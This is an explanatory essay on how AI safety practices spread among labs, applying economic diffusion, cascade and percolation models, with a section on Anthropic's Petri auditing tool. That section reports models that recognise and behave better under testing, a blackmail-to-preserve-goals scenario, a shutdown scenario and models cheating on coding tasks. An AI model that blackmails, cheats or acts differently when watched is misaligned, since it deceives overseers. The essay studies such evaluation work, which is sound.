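# How safety practices spread among AI labs and deployers: peer-learning models and the limits of imitation

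## What does it mean for a safety practice to spread?

A safety practice is a repeatable way of working meant to reduce harm from AI, such as a test that every model goes through before release or a rule about how a company trains its models. A practice often starts in one organisation, and others may then copy it, change it, arrive at it independently or ignore it. Economists and marketing researchers call the spread of a new product or method through a population *diffusion*, and they have built mathematical models of it. Some are peer-only models, in which everyone after the first few adopters takes up the product or method through contact with someone who already has it.

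The spread of safety practices matters because good methods often exist before most companies use them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the state of the art and the state of practice, and argues that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. On this view, better methods alone will not close the gap, because developers also need stronger incentives to adopt them.

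A developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Mistral. A deployer is an organisation that uses a model trained by someone else in its own product or work. One large deployer is the professional services firm KPMG, which is making Anthropic's model Claude available to more than 276,000 employees, according to Anthropic (2026). Some companies are both, such as Microsoft, which trains its own models and also sells products that run on OpenAI's.

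An organisation adopts a practice when it makes the practice part of its regular work, so running a test once out of curiosity does not count. Two people can still disagree about whether a company has adopted a practice, usually because they are looking at different parts of the practice.

### Statement, tool and know-how

A practice has three layers: the published statement that a company runs a certain test, the test itself, and the know-how needed to run it well and judge the results.

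Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is an open-source test of whether a language model deceives people, flatters them or helps with harmful requests. A researcher writes a short scenario. One AI model, the auditor, then acts it out with the model under test, making up the user's messages and the surrounding details as it goes. Another model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for misbehaviour. In an example from Anthropic, the researcher wants to know whether models resort to blackmail to preserve their goals, and gives the model under test the role of "Alex", an email oversight system at a fictional company.

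Anthropic's published statement about Petri is brief, and a rival could write one like it in an afternoon. Anthropic says the test has been part of its alignment assessment, the check on whether a model behaves as its makers intend, for every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Results appear in system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's testing when they release it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on the company's automated behavioural audit and better than Claude Mythos 5. It adds that Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house.

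The tool takes more work to build, but anyone can download it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 scenarios with each of two auditor models and had three judge models score every transcript, which comes to 1,086 scores per tested model.

The know-how is harder to identify. Many capable models can tell when they are being tested, and may behave better because of it. So the Petri team revised its scenarios by hand, giving people and places specific names, cutting phrases that hinted at a lack of oversight, and moving the temptation to misbehave to later in the conversation. Together with a filter for implausible behaviour by the auditor, these edits reduced the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of the test by a median of 47.3%. Several models also began to take less drastic action on their own initiative, but after reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that some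 had probably just missed the temptation now that it was less obvious. Someone who had downloaded Petri and looked only at the scores could easily have mistaken this for an improvement in the models.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how much more realistic a better-run audit can be. They showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and counted how often it mistook the audit for real use. The judge made this mistake 4.6% of the time with ordinary audits of coding tasks, and 32.8% of the time when the auditor could draw on real code, real tool definitions and real system prompts (the standing instructions that a company gives its model). Petri now includes this option, so the know-how has become part of the tool. The option does not help everywhere. In a scenario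 where the model learns that it will be shut down, the real materials left the figure near zero, while rewriting the scenario raised it to 15%. The more realistic coding audits did not significantly change how often the tested model cheated, but they gave more reason to trust the result.

Much of this kind of know-how is tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do but have not fully put into words, or cannot. *tl;dr* (2024), a software engineering paper, describes it as knowledge in an engineer's head that is hard to recover from code and that an organisation loses when the engineer leaves. Its counterpart is codified knowledge, which people have recorded in text, code or data for others to use.

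Each layer can spread without the others. Statements spread most easily, and the number of adopters depends heavily on which statement one counts. Frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which developers set out how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models, are an example. By December 2025, twenty companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, which include a promise to publish such a framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published one. Among the remaining signatories, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six with no framework, including Mistral, while IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices. Only seven of the twelve published frameworks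 include an intention to test models in a way that does not underestimate what they can do.

None of those counts shows what the companies do day to day. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points to commitments so vague that it is hard to tell whether a company has kept them. Zhu (2026) recalls in *Silent Revision* that sociologists have a name for the more general problem, in which organisations "decouple" the formal structure they display from the work they do.

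A developer can adopt a testing tool without the safety framework that gives the tool its purpose. The Chinese developer Z.ai has no published safety framework, yet it reports a score of 43.2% for its GLM-5 model on CyberGym, a test of whether AI can find security holes in real software. Anthropic used CyberGym to assess the cyber risk of Claude Opus 4.7. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade nine AI companies on safety, reports that Z.ai's use of the score was unrelated to risk assessment.

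A tool can also reach a direct competitor. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the company audited its model with an internal tool "built off of Petri 2.0", using scenarios handwritten by its staff. The card also includes a flattery test from Anthropic and a manipulation test from OpenAI. The Petri code moved from one lab to another within about three months of its release, but it is much harder to tell whether the skill moved with it. xAI says it reworked its version to make the audits more realistic, but the card gives rates of misbehaviour without the full scenarios behind them. Anthropic warns that the absolute level of Petri scores depends on the mix of scenarios, which is largely arbitrary, so two labs could run nearly the same software and publish scores that can't be compared.

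Know-how sometimes spreads separately from any particular test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, advises testers to read transcripts because a bug or a refusal can hide what a model can do, and it has helped set out seven steps for doing this rigorously. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a joint paper in which it, the UK institute and other evaluators pooled their experience of this work. A lab could apply those lessons to tests unrelated to Petri.

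### What one lab can see of another

A peer effect occurs when an organisation becomes more likely to adopt a practice because others it observes have adopted it. External influence is pressure or information that does not come from peers, such as a law, a standard or a publication. The two can be hard to distinguish in practice. Anthropic says its September 2023 framework encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months. That would be a peer effect, though Anthropic has an interest in claiming the credit. METR had introduced the idea of such policies that same year, so the three companies may also have drawn on a common outside source, and timing alone cannot separate the two explanations. Later adopters also faced laws, another external influence.

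For a peer effect to work at all, a lab has to see something of its rivals. There are four main ways:

- It can read their documents, including frameworks, system cards and the risk reports that Anthropic publishes with some passages blacked out.
- It can test their products, as Anthropic did when it ran Petri on GPT, Gemini and Grok models and found an elevated rate of user deception in Grok 4.
- It can study their incidents, once a company, a journalist or a lawsuit has made them public.
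- It can hire people who used to work there, who may bring skills that their former employer never wrote down.

This evidence leaves out a lot. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information, plus a survey that five of its nine companies answered. It could not assess how much the companies invest in protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, because they rarely disclose it. It also concedes that its method may undervalue safety culture, and that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice. A rival lab reading the same public record would presumably have the same difficulty.

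Labs can agree to show each other more, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 when each ran its own internal tests on the other's models. But they tested only models that were already public, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out.

### An unusual population

Models of diffusion usually work best with many adopters, whose individual quirks average out. Frontier AI has only a dozen or so large developers. If the population is the twelve companies with published frameworks, a single decision moves the share of adopters by more than eight percentage points, and a smooth curve fitted to twelve dates would deserve little confidence. These companies are also rivals that keep secrets, so a lab may watch a competitor for years without learning how it runs a particular test. A simple peer-only model leaves this out because it treats contact with an adopter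 as enough to pass on a practice.

Safety practices also change quickly, so a lab that copies a rival's framework may be copying a version the rival has already replaced. Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its framework in February 2026, two more versions in April and another in May, and METR's *Published company policies* already lists a later version, 3.4. Zhu found nine versions from Anthropic, five from xAI and four from Google DeepMind, but only one from each of five other developers. Companies had also replaced nine files with altered text under the same address or version label. When developers do announce revisions, Zhu estimates that their accounts fail to clearly identify 64% of material changes, or 30% on a more lenient count. Zhu used an AI model for the first round of coding and then checked part of it.

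With so few companies, one early choice could matter a lot. Path dependence means that the final outcome depends on the order of early events as well as the merits of the options. Puffert gives the example of railway gauge. More than half of the world's routes use the width that George Stephenson knew from coal tramways near Newcastle, although engineers have usually favoured a broader one. Critics, chiefly the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, reply that people who can foresee a bad outcome and coordinate their choices will normally avoid it. One possible source of path dependence is information contagion, in which a popular option gains more adopters because more is known about it.

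The general models come from economics and marketing, where they usually describe how consumers and firms choose products or technologies. Researchers have begun to apply them to the uptake of AI itself. The examples in *Toward a new AI winter* (2026) include AI patents in the United States, the staff and students of one American university, and more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Extending the models to safety practices at a dozen secretive labs is an inference that needs testing against what those labs have done. Extending them to deployers is also an inference, although deployers are far more numerous and may be more like the populations the models describe.

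## Why can early adopters decide which practice wins?

When newcomers learn only from earlier adopters, one of two practices that work equally well can gain a small lead by chance, and that lead can grow and last. If everyone chooses independently, each practice should end up with about half of the adopters.

Sometimes the lead lasts because the leading option does become better. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled technologies that improve as more people use them. In his model, adopters know exactly what each technology offers when they choose. If enough early adopters happen to prefer one technology, their use can improve it so much that later adopters choose it even if their own tastes favour the other.

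Arthur and Lane (1993), in *Information contagion*, found that a lead can also last when the products never change. In their model, only the amount newcomers know about each product changes.

### More users, less doubt

Buyers arrive one at a time and choose between product A and product B. A buyer cannot try either product first, so she asks a fixed number of earlier buyers, picked at random, which one they have and how well it has worked. She combines their reports with her earlier beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs from evidence. Then she picks the product that looks better to her, and later buyers may ask her about it.

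*Learning by the experience of others* (Narduzzo and Warglien, 1995) illustrates the model with a motorcyclist who wants a computer program for maintenance and asks ten other riders. If 80% of earlier buyers chose the same program, she will probably get about eight reports on that program and two on its rival.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that the reports on both programs average 50 points out of 100. The rider started out thinking that each was worth about 50, give or take 10, and she knows that individual experiences also vary by about 10 points. Her best guess is still 50 for both, but she now knows much more about the popular program. By Bayes' rule, eight reports reduce her uncertainty about it from 10 points to 3.3, while two reports reduce her uncertainty about the rare program only to 5.8.

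A buyer who does not mind risk would ignore that difference, but a risk-averse buyer will give up some expected quality to reduce her uncertainty. If she takes off a tenth of a point for each unit of variance (the square of her uncertainty), the popular program loses 1.1 points and the rare one loses 3.3. She will then choose the rare program only if it looks more than 2.2 points better. Otherwise she buys the popular one, which makes the next rider slightly more likely to meet one of its users.

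The buyer would have chosen the same program even if nobody would ever find out, so she isn't trying to conform. A large enough difference in quality outweighs the effect, and the less popular product usually keeps some buyers.

### A worked example with three informants

In *Generalized Urn Schemes and Technological Dynamics*, Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski (1994) studied a cruder rule for choosing between two equally good options. The rule is simple enough to work out by hand. A newcomer asks an odd number of adopters which option they use, but not how well it works. She then chooses the majority's option with a fixed probability, and otherwise the minority's.

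Take three informants and a probability of 0.9. If a share x of all adopters use A, the chance that all three informants use A is x³, and the chance that exactly two do is 3x²(1 − x). Added together, the chance of a majority for A is 3x² − 2x³. The newcomer can choose A because most of her informants use it and she follows them, or because most use B and she goes against them. Her chance of choosing A is therefore

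0.9(3x² − 2x³) + 0.1(1 − 3x² + 2x³) = 0.1 + 0.8(3x² − 2x³).

| Current share of A | Chance that the next adopter chooses A | Where the share tends to go |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.2% | up |
| 20% | 18.3% | down |
| 40% | 38.2% | down |
| 50% | 50.0% | nowhere |
| 60% | 61.8% | up |
| 80% | 81.7% | up |
| 90% | 87.8% | down |

A's share can settle only at a rest point, where the chance of choosing A equals that share. Setting the formula equal to x gives three rest points, at x = 0.5 and at about 0.15 and 0.85.

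The rest point at 0.5 is unstable. Close to it, each extra percentage point of share adds 1.2 points to the chance that the next adopter chooses A, so a small lead tends to grow. Near 0.15 and 0.85, each extra point adds only 0.6, so the share tends to return after a small disturbance. Dosi and colleagues prove that in the long run the market ends up near either of the outer points, and that the chance of an even split is zero. Neither option takes the whole market, because one newcomer in ten goes against her informants. *On "Badly Behaved" Dynamics* (Dosi and Kaniovski, 1994) shows that one option does take the whole market when newcomers always follow the majority.

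Early adopters matter most because each one makes up a larger part of the total. If four adopters are evenly split, the next choice moves A's share to 60% or 40%. If 1,000 are evenly split, a choice of A moves it to only 50.05%. By the time there are many adopters, the share has usually moved well toward one of the outer rest points.

Newcomers who consult three informants must also follow the majority more than about 83% of the time, or the market drifts back to an even split. With five informants, the threshold falls to about 77%. With only one, the market returns to an even split unless newcomers copy perfectly.

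These results describe large populations, and Dosi and Kaniovski advise caution when applying them to small ones. For a group the size of the frontier labs, one can follow the rule adopter by adopter and see that one early choice can largely determine later ones. Suppose that the first three adopters split two to one in favour of A, and that each newcomer asks three different adopters. The fourth adopter must ask all three, so it finds a majority for A and chooses A with probability 0.9. If it does choose A, the fifth has the same probability of choosing A, because a single user of B cannot be a majority of the three adopters asked. By the time there are twelve adopters, the chance that every newcomer has chosen A is 39%, and the chance that A is still ahead is 91%. If the newcomers had chosen by tossing coins, the chance that A was ahead would be 50%.

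### Identical products in Venice

Narduzzo and Warglien tested information contagion on economics and management students at Ca' Foscari University in Venice. The students came to a computer one at a time to choose between two products, A and B. The screen showed which product each of six randomly drawn predecessors had chosen and how well it had performed for them. After choosing, the student received her own performance score, which the computer added to the records for later students. The computer drew the scores for both products from the same range, so neither was better, but the students did not know this. Each student then chose between two supposedly improved products, C and D, which were also identical to each other.

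In a control session, students could try the products up to six times before choosing but saw nobody else's results. A second round of the main experiment used much longer sequences of students to test whether early leads lasted.

| Session | Students | Final A : B | Final C : D |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, 1 | 64 | 52 : 48 | 30 : 70 |
| First round, 2 | 30 | 20 : 80 | 23 : 77 |
| First round, 3 | 36 | 72 : 28 | 39 : 61 |
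| First round, 4 | 54 | 55 : 45 | 65 : 35 |
| Control (own trials) | 40 | 55 : 45 | 45 : 55 |
| Second round, 1 | 176 | 56 : 44 | 58 : 42 |
| Second round, 2 | 175 for A/B, 254 for C/D | 75 : 25 | 57 : 43 |
| Second round, 3 | 186 | 41 : 59 | 40 : 60 |

The 254-student result is the 176-student C/D sequence with 78 more students added, so it is not a separate run.

Five of the eight first-round results were more lopsided than 95% of coin-toss results would be, and the winner varied from run to run. Other runs fit the theory less well. In one, the shares stayed near half for a long time before they perhaps began to diverge. In another, an early lead vanished and the shares quickly became equal again, which Narduzzo and Warglien call the most troublesome case.

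The longer second round was meant to settle whether leads last, but its results are mixed. Coin tosses would almost never produce the most uneven split, 75 to 25, but in the other runs the leader finished with between 56% and 60%, close to what chance alone could produce. Narduzzo and Warglien note that the cumulative shares barely moved over the last 100 choices, and take this as support for lock-in. Some of that steadiness is arithmetic, since after 150 choices one more can shift a cumulative share by less than a percentage point. The control session ended near equality, as the theory predicts, but there was only one, with 40 students. The experiment is good evidence that early accidents can give one of two identical products a large lead, but weaker evidence that they usually do.

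Interviews suggested one reason for the variation. Hardly anyone reasoned like the buyer in Arthur and Lane's model, and most students relied on one of four rules of thumb:

- The mean rule: choose the product with the better average in the sample.
- The min rule: choose the product whose worst result is less bad.
- The max rule: choose the product with the single best result.
- The popularity rule: choose the product that most informants use.

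Students often switched to another rule when their first one gave a tie, and some changed rules between the two choices. In two runs the computer used the same sequence of random numbers, so identical behaviour would have produced identical paths. C won most of the market in one run and D in the other.

A more recent experiment suggests that people may copy one another less than such models assume. In *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026) had people in small networks repeatedly guess an unknown fact from a private hint and their neighbours' earlier guesses. The participants reacted too little to new information and copied better-informed neighbours too seldom. Guessing a fact differs from choosing a product, but such weak copying would make a market less likely to lock in.

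### When good reasoning gives a worse result

Lane and Vescovini (1995) worked out what happens to the market when everyone uses the same rule. With identical products and six informants, the outcome never depends on early accidents under the mean and min rules, but always does under the popularity rule. Under the max rule, market shares can settle almost anywhere.

They also found that when products differ in quality, careful Bayesian buyers can leave the worse one with a substantial share of the market, whereas buyers who follow a simple rule of thumb always give the better one the whole market.

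The max rule has this property, although it looks like the most naive of the four. One student explained it by saying that if the smartest user could get that result, he should be able to as well. If the products are identical, each informant is equally likely to have had the best result. So if 30% of adopters use A, the chance that the best result came from an A user is also 30%, and A's share has no tendency to move. If A is slightly better, that chance is higher than A's share, whatever the share is, so A gains ground until it has the whole market.

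A careful Bayesian may distrust a single excellent report about a rare product, because one report is weak evidence. That caution is sensible for her, but it also keeps a good product rare. A buyer who follows the max rule takes more risk and gives later buyers another report about the rare product.

Lane and Vescovini also found that giving buyers more information can shrink the better product's share. The majority rule shows how this can happen. If newcomers follow the majority of their informants 80% of the time, the market returns to an even split when each newcomer has three informants. With five, it moves towards roughly 71 to 29, with either option in the lead. The larger sample gives each newcomer a more accurate picture of what is popular, so popularity has more influence on the choice. An option that was slightly better but unlucky at the start could be stuck at around 29% with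 five informants, instead of about half with three.

If efforts to spread good practice mostly tell organisations which practices their peers use, those efforts may strengthen an early lead that had nothing to do with merit.

### Hearing results or seeing only choices

Arthur and Lane's buyers hear how well each product worked for the people they ask. In an information cascade, people see only what others chose, not what those people knew or how their choices turned out. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines a cascade as a situation in which it is best for people to ignore their own private information when choosing.

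In their basic example, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private hint that is more often right than wrong, and sees all the earlier choices. Ann goes first and follows her hint. Bob can work out Ann's hint from her choice. If his hint is the same, he does what she did, and if it is the opposite, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. If Ann and Bob both adopt, Carol should adopt too, even if her hint is bad, because Ann certainly had a good hint and Bob probably did, and together those outweigh hers. The next person learns nothing new from Carol's choice and is in the same position she was. So is everyone after that, and they all adopt based on two people's hints.

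If each hint is right 70% of the time, the line settles on the wrong choice about 25% of the time, however long it grows. If people could see one another's hints as well as their choices, they would almost certainly settle on the right choice eventually.

Cascades are also fragile. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that people in a cascade are close to indifferent between the options, so a small piece of public news can reverse the behaviour of everyone who comes later. In information contagion, by contrast, each new adopter can report their own result, so knowledge about the popular option keeps growing and becomes harder to overturn.

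Word of mouth can also lead everyone to the better option. In *Word-of-mouth learning*, Banerjee and Fudenberg (2004) prove that everyone ends up making the same choice under three conditions:

- Each newcomer asks at least two people.
- Those people are a representative sample of all users.
- Their reports on how satisfied they are carry at least some information.

Everyone ends up making the right choice if some reports are also strong enough to overturn newcomers' initial beliefs, and if newcomers know how popular each option would have been at the outset if it were the better one. Newcomers can then judge quality partly from popularity.

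The proof compares a newcomer with the existing population. If she copies one randomly chosen person, she will do as well, on average, as that population. With a second informant and some information about results, she can do slightly better, so average satisfaction keeps rising until everyone makes the same choice. With only one informant, if no single report is persuasive enough to change a newcomer's mind, each newcomer copies the person she asked, and the share of people using each practice stops changing.

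Biased samples can also prevent agreement. If unusual choices attract far more attention than their numbers warrant, even a population that has nearly agreed on the right option may drift away from it. Bias helps when satisfied users are more likely to speak up, because newcomers then hear more about the better option and the population moves towards it.

Early luck therefore matters much less in Banerjee and Fudenberg's model than in Arthur and Lane's, and different assumptions explain most of the difference. Banerjee and Fudenberg assume a population so large that chance averages out, and newcomers who care only about the expected result, so they do not mark down an option for being less well known. Some users also leave in every period, so early choices gradually drop out of the sample. Frontier labs look more like Arthur and Lane's buyers in two ways. A dozen labs are too few for chance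 to average out, and a lab that fears missing a dangerous behaviour has good reason to dislike uncertainty.

### Two rival ways to test for deception

Applying these models to AI labs is an inference, and a hypothetical case shows where it holds up and where it breaks down.

Suppose two methods for testing whether a model deceives its users catch the same problems at the same cost. In one, an AI auditor acts out invented scenarios, as in Petri. In the other, the lab replays the openings of real conversations and examines how the model continues them. Of the first three labs to adopt either method, two choose invented scenarios and one chooses replay.

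A fourth lab, choosing between the two methods, reads the other labs' system cards and perhaps hires someone who has worked at one of them. It learns more about invented scenarios than about replay, including how often they raise false alarms and how much staff time they take. Because a missed problem could be expensive, the lab prefers the method whose weaknesses it knows. The fifth lab can then learn about invented scenarios from three labs, but about replay from only one. This is information contagion, provided the labs disclose enough about their results. If they announce only which method they use, the fourth lab is closer to Carol's position in the cascade.

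Arthur assumed that adopting one technology tends to displace the other and that each adopter keeps what it has chosen, but neither assumption fits AI testing very well. A lab can run both methods on the same model, as xAI did when it used an audit based on Petri alongside tests from Anthropic and OpenAI. A lab that runs both also becomes a source of information about both. Labs can also combine methods, for example by starting with a real conversation and then letting the auditor take over. They are then no longer choosing between A and B, so the share of A doesn't mean much.

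Labs can also choose again with each new AI model. In the mathematical models of Dosi and colleagues, old choices are counted permanently, so each new one matters less and the shares settle down. In a fixed group of twelve labs that keep reconsidering, a late switch changes the shares as much as an early one. Vriend (2004), in *On Information-contagious Behavior*, found similar instability in a computer simulation of information contagion. Most agents would come to choose the same, better item, but this pattern kept breaking down and forming again.

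Even when labs can switch practices, an early majority can last for years if they keep deciding by imitation. Suppose that eleven of twelve labs use invented scenarios. One lab at a time reconsiders, asks three others, and follows the majority of them with probability 0.9. On average, it takes about 230 such decisions, or 19 per lab, before the group is evenly split. A lab that reconsidered with every major release could take years to make 19 decisions.

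Some features of testing would make an early lead last even longer. A lab that has scored its last five models with one method can't easily compare the next model with them if it switches. A widely used open-source tool may also improve because more people find its faults, so the early leader might actually become better than its rivals, as Arthur's technologies did.

Trying both methods has a much larger effect than switching. The Venice students who could test the products themselves ended close to an even split, and a lab can often do the same with published code. In the large population described earlier, newcomers ask three adopters and follow the majority 90% of the time. If more than one decision in six instead rests on the adopter's own trial of both methods, and these trials favour each method equally often, the outer rest points disappear and the market returns to an even split.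 Early adopters should therefore have less influence over which testing tool wins than over practices that a lab cannot easily try out, such as a rule for when to stop training a model.

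## When does a practice reach everyone, and when does it stall?

Even a practice with no rival can fail to reach organisations that would use it. In a peer-only model, organisations learn of a practice only from adopters, so a few refusals can cut off willing organisations whose only connections to adopters run through those that refused.

Mathematicians call the study of such gaps percolation theory, by analogy with liquid seeping through a porous material. According to Fibich and Levin's *Percolation of new products* (2020), marketing researchers first used it to try to explain why some films become hits and others flop. Erez, Moldovan and Solomon (2004), in *Social Anti-Percolation and Negative Word of Mouth*, compare willing buyers to islands. When few people are willing, the islands are small, and a product that lands on one cannot leave it. As more people become willing, bridges form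 until most of the islands have joined into one landmass.

### A random network with four contacts on average

In a simple model, thousands of organisations are linked at random, with an average of four contacts each. A safety practice takes resources to run, and only some organisations are willing to commit them. One of these starts using the practice.

If 20% are willing, the first adopter has on average 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 willing contacts. Each of them passes the practice to another 0.8 on average, and so on. The expected total, counting the first adopter, is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 5. On average, the practice stops after about five adopters, whether the network has ten thousand members or a million.

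If 50% are willing, each adopter has two willing contacts on average, and the practice can keep growing. It still misses some organisations that would have adopted it. Let S be the share of willing organisations that belong to the one large connected group. A willing organisation is outside that group only if none of its contacts belongs to it. It has 2S such contacts on average, and in a random network the chance of having none is e^(−2S). So

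S = 1 − e^(−2S),

which gives S ≈ 0.80. The practice can reach about 80% of the willing, or 40% of all organisations. The other willing organisations sit in small pockets, and if the first adopter happens to be one of them, the practice goes almost nowhere. A single starting point therefore fails about one time in five.

| Share willing | Willing contacts per organisation | Share of the willing in the large group | Share of all organisations |
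|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | almost none | almost none |
| 30% | 1.2 | 31% | 9% |
| 40% | 1.6 | 64% | 26% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 80% | 40% |
| 75% | 3.0 | 94% | 71% |

The percolation threshold is the level of willingness or connection below which a practice passed only from peer to peer dies out locally. In this network the threshold is 25% willing, where each adopter has one willing contact on average. Possible reach rises abruptly around this point. Among 10,000 organisations, it goes from a handful of adopters at 20% willing to more than 900 at 30%.

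The threshold also depends on how evenly the contacts are spread. *Network robustness and fragility* (Callaway et al., 2000) gives exact solutions for random networks with any distribution of contacts. If every organisation had exactly four contacts, one that had learned of the practice from a contact would have only three left to tell, and the threshold would rise to one third. If instead one organisation in ten had 22 contacts and the rest had two, the average would still be four, but more than half of all links would lead to these hubs, and the threshold would fall to about 8%. This lower threshold holds only if the hubs are as likely to be willing as anyone else.

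### What a little outside influence changes

The best-known model of adoption, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, does not rely on peers alone. An organisation can adopt because of external influence, such as advertising or the press, or because others have adopted. If f is the share that has adopted so far, adoption grows at the rate

df/dt = (1 − f)(p + qf).

The first factor is the share that has yet to adopt. The second is the rate at which each of those organisations does so. External influence contributes p at all times. The peer effect contributes qf, which is zero at the start and rises to q when everyone else has adopted. If nobody has adopted at time 0, the solution is

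f(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t)).

With external influence p = 0.01 and peer effect q = 0.1, about 42% have adopted the practice by time 20 and 88% by time 40. (The time unit is arbitrary and could be a month.) Without the peer effect, the figures would be 18% and 33%. Without external influence, nobody would adopt the practice, because there would be nobody to copy.

In this example, external influence directly accounts for only about 24% of adoptions over the whole run, and peers account for the rest. Erez and colleagues cite a similar estimate from marketing research, in which word of mouth produces as much as 80% of sales. Such figures can make external influence seem less important than it is.

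Fibich and Levin show why that would be a mistake. They were interested in rooftop solar panels. The best predictor of whether a household installs them is a neighbour who already has them, but up to 40% of homes are unsuitable. On a large square grid, a product that spreads only between neighbours gets stuck in isolated pockets once more than about 41% of households, chosen at random, cannot adopt it. Fibich and Levin added external influence and simulated a grid of 10,000 households just below and just above that point, and the two adoption curves hardly differed. External influence keeps producing new first adopters everywhere, including inside the isolated pockets, so it no longer matters much whether the pockets connect.

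In theory any external influence above zero removes the threshold, but a slight one may take a very long time to do so. A pocket of five willing organisations waits 20 units of time on average for its first adopter if the external influence, p, is 0.01, but 2,000 units if p is 0.0001. For anyone with a deadline, the second case is little different from a permanent stall. Fibich and Levin's simulations just above and below the threshold used a peer effect ten times as strong as the external influence. With ratios of 20 and 100, their simple formula for the effect of the gaps became inaccurate for some levels of unsuitability, because a product would fill a pocket and then be unable to spread from it.

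Organisations that cannot adopt a practice also slow down those that can. If a share α of a fully connected population cannot adopt, the market shrinks to 1 − α and the peer effect falls to (1 − α)q. The peer effect falls because each organisation divides its attention among all its contacts, including those that will never adopt. If half the population cannot adopt and p and q are the same as before, 28% of the organisations that can adopt have done so by time 20 instead of 42%, and 63% by time 40 instead of 88%.

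External influence, p, only informs or persuades organisations that could already adopt the practice. A subsidy or a law can do more than p describes, because it can change how many organisations are willing or able to adopt.

### Why tight clusters can hold a practice back

In *Networks, Percolation, and Consumer Demand*, Zeppini and Frenken (2018) tested the common assumption that close-knit communities are good at spreading new ideas. They simulated 10,000 consumers with an average of four links each. They started with a ring in which everyone knew the two nearest people on either side, then redirected some of the links to people chosen at random. Redirecting about 1% of the links produces a "small world", in which most of a person's contacts still know one another but a few shortcuts connect distant parts of the ring.

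| Links redirected at random | Steps until spread ends, if everyone is willing | Share that must be willing for wide spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 693 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 328 | 94% |
| 1% | 73 | 82% |
| 10% | 16 | 54% |
| All | 9 | 33% |

The willingness figures come from formulas for infinitely large networks, and the simulated thresholds for the most clustered networks were somewhat lower. The 33% in the last row applies when everyone has exactly four contacts, but the figure is 25% when four is the average, as in the earlier example.

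A few shortcuts make spread almost ten times faster when everyone is willing, but they barely help when many people are not. In the small-world network with 1% of links redirected, more than four in five people must be willing before a product spreads widely. This is because when a person's contacts all know one another, most of their links lead to someone who has already heard the news. So clustered networks with a few shortcuts can spread a practice faster than the plain ring, but not far when many people are unwilling. The fully random network spreads it both faster and farther.

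Zeppini and Frenken note that Damon Centola's 2010 experiment on the spread of behaviour found instead that clustering helped. They suggest that links in their model carry only information, whereas people deciding whether to change their behaviour may also want to see several others do it first. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (2024) tests this more systematically. Clustering helps most when people will not adopt a behaviour without encouragement from several contacts. When extra contacts only raise the chance of adoption, random links usually spread a behaviour further. Clustered networks outperformed random ones by five per cent or more only if encouragement from extra contacts at least doubled the basic chance of adoption, and real-world studies rarely find an effect that strong.

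Someone who rejects a product can break the chain of adoption and also put neighbours off the product, an effect that Erez and colleagues modelled. In their model, each person has a standard between 0 and 1 and adopts only a product whose quality exceeds it. Suppose the quality is 0.6 and someone with a standard of 0.8 rejects it. The shortfall is 0.2, and if half of that is added to each neighbour's standard, a neighbour at 0.55 moves to 0.65 and will now refuse a product they would have adopted. These increases add up, and they affect the people who would hear of the product next. The threshold for spreading rises sharply, and when the effect is strong enough no product spreads widely, even though only a tiny fraction of the potential market has rejected it. A lab that dropped a safety test and told others it was a waste of time might have a similar effect, though nobody seems to have measured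 this.

A newcomer's chances also depend on what people already use. In *The Network Origins of Entry*, Campbell, Ushchev and Zenou (2024) study a market where everyone knows the established product and can learn of a new one only by word of mouth. The newcomer gains either a substantial audience or practically none, depending on two network statistics that reflect how many contacts people have and how unevenly those contacts are distributed.

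The established firm can keep a new product from spreading by setting its own price low enough that few people buy the new product and tell others about it. In a sparse network it doesn't need to do this, because the newcomer would stay unknown anyway. In a denser network it has to cut its price to keep the newcomer out, and in a still denser one it does better to accept the competition. Campbell and colleagues also find that an established firm that knows how many friends each customer has should offer lower prices to the best-connected ones.

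The analogy with safety practices is loose, because most established tests have no owner who can cut their price to keep a better test out. But a cheap test that is already part of labs' routines could keep a better one out without anyone intending it, since few labs would try the alternative and there would be little experience of it to pass on.

### A dozen labs that read each other's publications

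A sharp threshold appears only in large populations, and a dozen frontier labs are too few to show one. The labs can also all read one another's publications, so a lab can hear about a practice without a chain of willing intermediaries. Zeppini and Frenken note in passing that in a fully connected network, one adopter is enough to inform everyone, and everyone who is willing adopts. If six of twelve labs are willing to pay for a published test, those six will run it, and further publicity will not add any others.

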